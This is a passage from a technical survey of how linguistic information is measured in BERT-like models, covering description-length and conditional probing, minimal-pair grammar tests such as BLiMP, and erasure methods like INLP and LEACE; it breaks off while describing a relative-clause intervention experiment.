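A probe's accuracy measures how well it performs after training, but not how hard the task was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both by treating probing as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the word vectors, but only the sender has the tags, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible.

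A good probe makes the message shorter. If it gives the correct tag a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that tag, so a tag with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and a near-certain one takes almost none. However, the receiver doesn't have the trained probe. The online code solves this by having both sides train the same probe as the tags arrive:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ tags without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags.
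2. Both sides train identical probes on these examples.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block of tags, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far.
4. They repeat the third step until the receiver has all the tags.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and j runs over the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled with each step.

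An invented example with 1,000 words and four tags illustrates the difference between a regular task and a random one:

| Block | Real tags (bits) | Random tags (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words, no probe | 100 × 2.0 = 200 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 |
| Next 300, probe trained on 100 | 300 × 1.0 = 300 | 300 × 1.8 = 540 |
| Last 600, probe trained on 400 | 600 × 0.2 = 120 | 600 × 0.9 = 540 |
| Total | 620 | 1,280 |

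Once trained on all 1,000 words, the two probes might be equally accurate. But the random tags take twice as many bits, because their probe needed more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, with a large probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
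|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a vector without context can't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb, whereas each word's random tag never changes. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

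Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save. It gave similar results. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each and shrank to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

The longer code for random tags is partly a foregone conclusion. Nothing in any vector can help to predict the random tag of a word that hasn't occurred yet, so the sender has to pay for each new word in full. Comparing trained with untrained networks is more informative about the vectors. On an edge-probing dataset, Voita and Titov measured the online code for ELMo's word vectors, for its first layer with random weights, and for the same layer after training:

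| Task | Word vectors (kilobits) | Random weights (kilobits) | Trained weights (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |

Even with random weights, mixing information from neighbouring words shortens the code for parts of speech by more than a third, but nearly all of the saving for semantic roles comes from training. Accuracy makes the gap between trained and random weights look small for parts of speech, at 97.8% and 95.7% respectively.

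Researchers using this measure still have to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. Code length also grows with the number of examples, so raw lengths can be compared only within the same dataset.

### When one property predicts another

A property can be easy to extract because it correlates with another one. Part of speech, for instance, largely follows from word identity. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline probe trained on the word vectors alone, but the result can be misleading.

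A vector could record only what context adds, such as that "love" is a verb in one sentence and "bank" is a noun in another, and record nothing for "the" or "dog". A probe using only this vector would tag fewer words correctly than one using a plain word vector, because most words aren't ambiguous. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's would then give a negative number, even though the vector holds exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

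Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, gives the baseline to both probes. If B is the word's vector without context and R its contextual vector, they compute

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space. R gets credit only for what it adds to B. The nonsense-word test has a similar aim but changes the sentences instead of the probe's input.

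On RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture, ordinary baseline subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Under conditional probing, the contextual part of that information persisted into much deeper layers, while the part already available from the word itself faded. The differences between layers also shrank for dependency labels, but the results for named entities and sentiment didn't change.

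Different measures give different answers about which of ELMo's two contextual layers better represents parts of speech. Linear probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that layer 1 might lead in accuracy because word identity is easier to extract from it. Conditional probing partly supports this, since layer 1's lead shrinks from 0.20 bits against 0.16 with simple subtraction to 0.22 against 0.20 after conditioning on the word. Layer 1 also does better on description length. Layer 2's higher selectivity therefore seems to reflect weaker information about word identity more than better information about grammar.

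Conditional probing controls only for the baseline the researcher supplies. For instance, if the baseline contains the word but not its neighbours, a probe can still use the fact that nouns often follow "the".

### Reconstructing vectors from linguistic features

Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare, because some properties, such as lexeme identity, have far more possible labels than others. A score also doesn't measure how much of the vector a property accounts for.

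Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's vector from a list of known features. They score it by the share of the variance that it fails to explain:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the sum of squared errors and SS_tot is the total variation in the vectors. They then leave out one group of features, refit the regression and record how much UV rises. If it rose from 0.50 to 0.60 without the syntactic features, those features would account for a tenth of the variance that no other feature in the list can explain.

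Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their lexical features were 100-dimensional fastText vectors. Their syntactic features were each word's part of speech, dependency label, position, and depth in the tree, along with the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence.

Removing either the lexical or the syntactic features always raised the unexplained variance, and removing the lexical ones raised it more than removing the syntactic ones did. The results for RoBERTa and ModernBERT were similar. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlations with word identity can't account for all the syntactic information in the vectors.

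The larger lexical share is partly due to the number of dimensions in the fastText vectors. In the speech model wav2vec2, the vectors kept 57% of their contribution when reduced to 25 dimensions and 29% when reduced to 10. Shen and colleagues therefore advise caution in ranking groups of features. They didn't report this check for BERT.

Some of the independent contribution of syntax may have nothing to do with grammar, because two of the "syntactic" features are word position and sentence length, and BERT adds a position vector to every token at the input. The fastText vectors are also an incomplete control for lexical information. A linear classifier could correctly predict a word's part of speech from them only 62.8% of the time, far less often than word identity allows, so the part-of-speech feature may supply information about the word that these vectors lack. The experiment makes it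 likely that BERT's vectors contain more than these lexical features, but it doesn't isolate syntax.

A probe can also decode features that explain very little of the variance in a model's representations. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2 to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers with some success, even though phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. The phonetic information could still affect the model's output, because later weights can amplify a small difference between vectors and ignore a large one.

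### Why none of these measures shows use

Suppose the last component of a fine-tuned classifier's final CLS vector is 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the output layer's weights for that component are all zero. A linear probe could read the subject's grammatical number perfectly. It would need few examples to learn how, so the description would be short. Conditional probing would show that the vector contains whatever information about grammatical number the baseline lacked, and grammatical number would help to reconstruct the vector. But switching the last component from 0 to 1 could never change the classifier's label.

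Real models can also encode properties that their task doesn't require, as experiments on tense in inference models showed. Shen and colleagues say that their method can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

Comparisons across models give another reason not to infer grammatical ability from a probe score. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* found that models' syntax probe scores didn't predict their performance on minimal pairs, whether overall, on individual constructions, or on especially difficult pairs. This doesn't prove that any particular model fails to use the syntax in its vectors.

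The number of probing studies on BERT-like models in Graichen and colleagues' review fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened on a model to test directly whether it uses the information it encodes, for example by erasing that information from its vectors and checking whether its predictions changed.

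## Testing the pretrained model's word predictions for grammar and meaning

To test whether grammar affects BERT's own predictions, which probes don't use, researchers hide a word and compare the probabilities BERT gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical replacement. Pretrained BERT usually ranks the right verb form higher, even after several distracting nouns, but adding "not" to a simple statement often doesn't change which completions it favours.

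### Choosing the verb

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) gave BERT complete sentences with one verb masked and compared the scores of the verb's singular and plural forms. In "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway, ___ anti-dyspeptic effects", where two singular nouns stand between the plural subject and the verb, BERT is right if it scores "have" higher than "has". Random guessing would be right half the time.

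On sentences from Wikipedia, BERT-base chose the correct verb form 97% of the time with either one distracting noun or four. Meaning could have helped, because herbs, for example, have effects more often than caraway does. A second set of sentences made meaning less useful by replacing the content words with random ones of the same part of speech and inflection. On these, BERT-base's accuracy was 83%, compared with about 74% for an earlier recurrent model. Its accuracy was similar without distracting nouns (84%) and with one (81%), so the odd word combinations seem to have lowered it more than the distractors did.

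A third set consists of hand-built sentences. The table gives percentages correct for selected patterns.

| Pattern | Example | BERT-base | Recurrent model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | the guard laughs | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | the guards near the door laugh | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Relative clause before the verb | the game that the guard hates is bad | 89 | 50 | 85 |
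| The same without "that" | the game the guard hates is bad | 86 | 52 | 82 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | the guards that the cook likes hurt themselves | 80 | 55 | 87 |

BERT did about as well as people on most of these patterns. But Goldberg warns against a strict comparison with the recurrent model, which was trained on less data. The recurrent model also processed the sentence from left to right, while BERT received the words after the gap as well. Goldberg also dropped verbs that BERT's vocabulary lacks as single tokens. The dropped verbs tend to be rarer, so the remaining sentences were probably easier. BERT-large did no better than BERT-base on many of the patterns.

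### Scoring whole sentences

Contrasts that involve word order or several words need a score for the whole sentence, because masking one verb can't test them. GPT-2 provides this score directly, since the probability of a sentence is the product of each word's probability given the previous words. BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, so multiplying its predictions doesn't give the probability of the sentence.

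Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) instead. They masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities of the original tokens:

PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | W∖ₜ),

where W∖ₜ is the sentence W with token t masked. The score is negative, and the sentence with the score closer to zero wins. The Japanese tutorial *MLM Scoring を使って、BERT から文章の「自然さ」を計算する* gives an example for BERT-base:

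| Sentence | I | have | a | dog / dogs | . | PLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a dog. | −0.62 | −2.00 | −0.19 | −5.97 | −0.13 | −8.91 |
| I have a dogs. | −0.75 | −1.65 | −5.53 | −11.77 | −0.13 | −19.83 |

The error lowers the score twice, because "dogs" is unlikely after "a" and "a" is unlikely before "dogs". The probability of "a" falls from about 83% to 0.4%. In a left-to-right model, the mismatch would lower the score only at the noun.

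BERT also favours the correct verb in a harder example from the documentation of a scoring library on PyPI, the Python package index. It scores "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" at −13.96 and the version with "is" lower, at −23.42. The Polar Probe tended to misparse such sentences, so a model can favour the right verb even when a probe of its vectors returns the wrong tree.

PLL measures how well the parts of a sentence predict each other, rather than how likely the sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrate this with "San Francisco". GPT-2 gives it a log probability of −8.69, mostly because "San" is a rare way to start. RoBERTa gives it a PLL of −1.01, because each word is easy to predict from the other.

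The same property inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) point out in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that BERT can easily guess the first piece of "souvenir" when it sees the other two. When scoring each piece, their corrected method also masks the later pieces of the same word. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on the BLiMP benchmark from 84.2% to 84.7%. Masking all of a word's pieces at once lowered it to 83.1%, so differences of about a point between models may depend on the scoring method.

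### Minimal pairs across English grammar

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. A model is right when it scores the acceptable sentence in a pair higher than the unacceptable one.

The table shows the results for BERT-base with Kauf and Ivanova's corrected score. In each example, the acceptable version comes first. The last column shows how often individual human raters chose the acceptable sentence.

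| Area | Example | BERT-base (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair/chairs. | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves/herself. | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke/broken the unicycle. | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla. | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | one important book and … a few / one book and … a few important | 89.6 | 85.0 |
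| Negative polarity items, such as "ever" | The truck has clearly/ever tipped over. | 85.0 | 88.1 |
| Filler–gap (displaced phrases) | Brett knew what/that many waiters find. | 83.0 | 86.9 |
| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him/himself. | 82.3 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | There was bound/unable to be a fish escaping. | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing/boasting Mark. | 81.0 | 90.0 |
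| Islands (limits on forming questions) | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 75.0 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than/at most six guys. | 69.8 | 86.6 |
| All pairs | | 84.7 | 88.6 |

BERT-base matches or beats individual raters on subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement. It trails them most on quantifiers, where the contrast depends on what "at most" means under negation. The pairs are clearer than the overall human figure suggests, because the majority of 20 raters agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

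With the original PLL, BERT-base also beat GPT-2, 84.2% to 82.6%, although that version of GPT-2 has three times as many parameters and was trained on more than twice as much text. Salazar and colleagues attribute such gains to BERT's use of context on both sides of a word. In "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill have/has resembled those photographs", GPT-2 scored "has" higher than the correct "have", perhaps because it processed the verb right after a singular name.

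Templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in score still reflects grammar. This argument supports the comparison within a pair but doesn't guarantee that the results carry over to ordinary text. A model could also choose between "that chair" and "that chairs" from the two neighbouring words alone, without using a syntactic tree.

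Graichen and colleagues pooled BLiMP results from 25 papers. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. They describe this as a contrast between formal syntax and the areas where syntax interacts with meaning. Ellipsis is an exception, possibly because BLiMP tests only a few easy cases of it. The average score was 72%, well below BERT-base's. Larger models and those with more training data generally did better. Models that did well in one area also tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general ability rather than separate skills.

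### Role reversal, categories and negation

A grammatical completion can still make no sense. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested whether BERT's completions make sense, using sentences from psychology experiments in which participants filled in the last word or had their brain responses to it recorded.

One set reverses who does what to whom. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but a poor one when "customer" and "waitress" trade places. BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate sentence for 75.0% of the items, and BERT-large for 86.4%. The gap exceeded 0.01 for only 31.8% of the items with BERT-base and 43.2% with BERT-large, while the average gap in how often people supplied the verb was 0.233. This threshold is strict for verbs with a low probability in both sentences, since even a drop from 0.009 to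 almost zero would not meet it. But even BERT-large ranked "served" first in both versions of the restaurant sentence.

BERT-large's five most probable words included people's most common answer for 37.5% of the role-reversal sentences. Replacing the object with a generic word cut this to 18.2%, and replacing the subject cut it to 21.6%. BERT-base's rate fell from 27.3% to 26.1% when the object was replaced and to 22.7% when the subject was. The larger model therefore seems to combine the two nouns, while BERT-base can often make its prediction from just one.

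Another set requires common sense. One item describes a touchdown and then continues, "There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of". BERT-large's top prediction was the expected word for 35.3% of these items, and for 17.4% when Ettinger shuffled the words of the opening sentence. So word order matters, but BERT-large can still complete some items without it because a word like "touchdown" is enough to suggest "football".

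BERT was much better at predicting category membership. For statements such as "A robin is a ___", the right category was always among its five most probable words. The right category was the top prediction only 38.9% of the time for BERT-base and 44.4% for BERT-large, but every wrong top prediction repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy". When Ettinger compared the true ending with the false one, such as "bird" with "tree", both models gave the true ending a higher probability every time.

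In the negated versions, both models were wrong every time. After "A robin is not a", they gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree". Both models did better on negated statements that people might actually make. In sentences such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability in all cases, and BERT-base in 87.5%. On less natural negated sentences, both scored 0%. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more frequent in the training data. These extra sets are very small, and the percentages are consistent with only eight sentences per condition.

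BERT may still use "not" in some contexts, despite the robin result. Its 85% on negative polarity items suggests that it often recognises where "ever" can occur, which depends partly on negation. BERT is also trained to predict the words people write, whether or not they make a sentence true. People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so a related word may be a reasonable guess even if it makes the sentence false. Human brain responses 400 milliseconds after the last word show a similar bias towards "bird", although people judge the sentence easily once they have time.

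Evidence from 2026 on whether later models still fail the robin test is indirect. Graichen and colleagues combined 1,557 accuracy scores from studies that didn't use benchmarks, covering 113 languages and work published up to July 2025. In their statistical model, accuracy on negation and negative polarity items, taken together, is below the average for all phenomena. This suggests the weakness extends beyond the original BERT. But the estimate mixes old and new models and doesn't come from rerunning the robin test, so it can't establish that the strongest text generators of 2026 would fail it.

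### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If the trees that probes recover guide a model's word predictions, models with clearer trees might make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including RoBERTa but not BERT. Of these, 21 generate text from left to right, seven are encoders, and four pair an encoder with a generator.

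They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's input vector from its vectors at later layers.

A control probe tested whether any link with grammar might just reflect the general quality of the vectors. It predicted the distance between the context-free GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech.

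Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a regression with one data point per model:

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε,

where y is accuracy on BLiMP, x is the probe's score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and ε is the error. A slope β₁ of 0.1 would mean that a probe score 10 points higher goes with accuracy one point higher. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe score accounts for, after a correction that can make it negative.

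| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governing word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the governing-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

None of the syntax probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The control probe did at one choice of layer, but the effect was tiny. In separate analyses of each area of grammar, the first two syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy only on reflexive agreement. The control probe, which was not trained on anything grammatical, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation of this kind is weak evidence that syntax in the vectors explains performance.

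A more specific test used four difficult BLiMP sets and examined only the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between "prints" and the verb in "The prints of every vase aggravate/aggravates Nina". For most models on three of the four sets, whether the model found the link matched whether it preferred the grammatical sentence in only 40% to 60% of cases, including those where it failed at both.

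This match rate is hard to interpret without the success rates of both the probe and the model. If a probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right, the two can match in at most 60% of cases, however closely they are related. A low match rate may therefore partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

### What a comparison across models can show

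The regressions are a good reason not to use a syntax probe's score as a measure of a model's grammatical ability, but they don't rule out a modest relation between the two. A rough 95% confidence interval for the slope, calculated from the structural probe's figures, runs from −0.04 to 0.30. Many of the 32 models are also closely related, including four sizes of GPT-2 and five versions of Llama, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

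Probe scores and accuracy could have zero correlation across models even if every model used syntax. Suppose models A and B both choose verbs by finding the subject. A probe recovers 80% of the links in A and 70% in B, perhaps because B stores some of them in a form the probe can't read. B has had more training and gets 95% of the pairs right, compared with 90% for A. B then has the lower probe score but the higher accuracy, yet removing the information about the subject would make both models less accurate.

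A strong correlation would be inconclusive too, since more training could improve the probe scores and the grammatical choices independently.

Comparing sentences within one model avoids differences between models in size and training data. For each model and each of BLiMP's 67 sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe recovered more of the tree in pairs that the model got right than in pairs it got wrong. It recovered significantly more for at least five models in only eight sets. This counts against a close connection between how well the probe recovers the whole tree and whether the model chooses the right sentence. But the right choice in a minimal pair often depends on a single link in the tree, and errors elsewhere lower the probe's score without affecting that choice.

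## Removing or editing linguistic information inside the model

Comparing models doesn't show whether any one of them uses the syntax in its vectors, so researchers also remove or edit information inside a single model. In pretrained BERT, such tests indicate that part of speech and grammatical number affect word predictions. Phrase boundaries hardly affect these predictions at the final layer, even though a probe can find the boundaries there. The main difficulty is changing one property without damaging others.

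### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased one linguistic property at a time from BERT-base's final vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on. What remains lies in the classifier's null space, where all vectors get the same scores.
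3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, in case other directions also reveal the property, and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

For a classifier with a single weight vector w, step 2 subtracts each vector's component along w, as Acevedo and colleagues did with their syntactic direction. If w = (1, 1) and a word's vector is (3, 1), that component is (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1). The new score is 1 − 1 = 0, and every other projected vector also scores 0. A property with more labels needs more weight vectors. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, and erasing it took 22 rounds, which removed 264 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions.

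Removing that many directions could harm word prediction whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also compared BERT's accuracy when it can see the word and mostly has to reproduce its input (94%) with its accuracy when the word is masked, as in pretraining (57% to 58%). The table gives the accuracy after each intervention, in percent.

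| Property | Directions removed, word visible | Random control | Property erased | Directions removed, word masked | Random control | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Entity type | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
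| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Coarse part of speech matters. Erasing it lowers performance by 32 points when the word is visible and 24 when it is masked, while the random control lowers it by less than 5 points in either setting.

The even larger drop for dependency labels, from 94.1% to 7.1%, shows very little. Removing 738 random directions leaves only 30 of the vector's 768 dimensions and lowers accuracy to 12.3%, so only about 5 of the 87 points lost are specific to dependency labels. In the masked setting, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the vector has dimensions. Neither the targeted nor the random removal left anything of the vector, which is why both scores are 4.7%.

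Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but is apparently unused. A linear probe on the final layer could tell whether a visible word starts a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt performance. With masked words, erasing it lowered performance by at most about a point more than the control did. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, because erasing them from single layers had its largest effect between layers 5 and 7 for masked words.

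Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy was unrelated to how much damage erasure did. Their calculation used the dependency result without subtracting the damage done by the control. Subtracting it gives a rank correlation of about 0.6 across the six properties. Six properties are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, so the phrase-boundary result is the better argument against inferring from a probe score that a model uses a property.

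Removing part-of-speech information mainly affected predictions of function words. Accuracy on masked words fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". English has few determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing a masked word's part of speech narrows the choice much more for determiners.

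In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property by attaching the correct label to each altered vector and retraining the output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered completely, to 97.3% for visible words and 66.5% for masked ones. For dependency labels, it reached only 73.8% and 20.5%, so INLP had evidently removed a great deal besides the labels. Full recovery is limited evidence that INLP removed only part of speech, because the true part of speech of a masked word is information BERT never had, and it could compensate for other losses.

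### Erasing with less damage

INLP removes far more than necessary. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the vectors for every label have the same mean. Making the means equal is therefore enough, and this requires removing at most one direction fewer than there are labels. In an experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

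A simpler method, mean projection, removes the directions that run from each label's mean to the mean of all the other vectors. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, but it finds the linear edit that moves the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, and W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the correlated part.

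A two-dimensional example shows how mean projection and LEACE differ. Let the first coordinate of a noun's vector be 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and let the second be the same value plus an unrelated quantity u that averages zero. A plural noun with u = 4 has the vector (1, 5). The means for plurals and singulars are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 1) and produces (−2, 2). LEACE accounts for the other variation in the second coordinate, so it subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (0, 4), where the second coordinate is u. A linear classifier can't tell from either result whether the noun is plural, but mean projection moves the vector by a squared distance of 18 and LEACE by 2. A smaller move gives later parts of the network an input closer to what they were trained on.

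In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with all three methods. Each cell shows the accuracy after erasure, then the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, accuracy is 94.1% for visible words and 57.0% for masked ones.

| Word | Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
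|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Visible | Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Visible | Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |
| Masked | Dependency label | 17.0 / 9.2 | 44.6 / 56.7 | 48.2 / 56.5 |
| Masked | Detailed part of speech | 13.9 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 56.7 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
| Masked | Coarse part of speech | 33.3 / 54.3 | 48.6 / 56.9 | 50.4 / 56.7 |

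With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for both dependency labels and detailed part of speech. The control was probably too harsh. In the masked setting, the 738 directions INLP found for dependency labels overlapped so much that removing them eliminated only 425 dimensions, whereas 738 random directions hardly overlap. The comparison is therefore uninformative regardless of the result.

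With the newer methods, the random control barely lowers accuracy, so the remaining effects are easier to trust. When LEACE removes dependency labels, accuracy on masked words falls about 8 points more than with its control. The difference is about 19 points for detailed part of speech and 6 for coarse part of speech. Dependency labels seem to matter for word prediction, but much less than they appeared to from the original 87-point drop. Some of the 8-point difference may come from losing part-of-speech information, because the two properties overlap. Determiners, for instance, nearly always have the same dependency label. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, although they found similar results whenever they repeated a run.

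Dependency labels also give only the type of each link, so erasing them doesn't test whether BERT uses whole trees.

### Where part of speech matters

Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer at a time, with the words visible. LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so that effect is hard to attribute to part of speech. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, but for masked words part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. The late peak may therefore reflect how BERT reproduces a word it can see rather than how it predicts a missing one.

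Later layers can also restore information erased from an earlier one. Linear methods leave any information that a linear classifier can't detect, and later layers may convert it back into a form that one can. After INLP erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure in the upper layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. An effect that peaks at layer 11 could therefore mean that BERT depends on the information there, or just that few layers remain to rebuild it.

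Belrose and colleagues prevented such repairs by applying LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They tested it on text-generating models, not BERT. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a property depends heavily on how cleanly the method removes it. Even LEACE may do more than intended, since the loss in the largest Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than the 2.66 expected from a model that uses only token frequencies.

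Information about a property can also remain after erasure if other properties are correlated with it. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if the direction for number were perfectly erased, the verb's identity would still reveal its number, so removing all information about number would require removing word identity too. They therefore measure the information as if the direction for number and the rest of the vector varied independently. By this measure, a single direction found by LEACE contained much of the information about verb number in the language models they studied, and changing a vector's component along it could control the number of the next verb. The same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

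### Editing a relative clause

Erasure leaves a model with vectors unlike any it normally computes. Researchers can instead replace one value of a property with another and check whether the output changes as grammar predicts. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), using sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy." The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If the edit makes BERT treat the gap as part of the clause, BERT should become more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers".

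They first used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. All the training sentences were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so these directions were unlikely to contain verb number. If w₁ to w₈ are the directions, each of length 1, and h_N is the part of the vector outside them, the edited vectors are

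h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ (inside the clause)

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ (outside the clause).

The signs put the vector on the chosen side of all eight boundaries. The factor α, which they set to 4, makes the edit larger. They applied the edit to the masked verb at one layer and ran the remaining layers normally.

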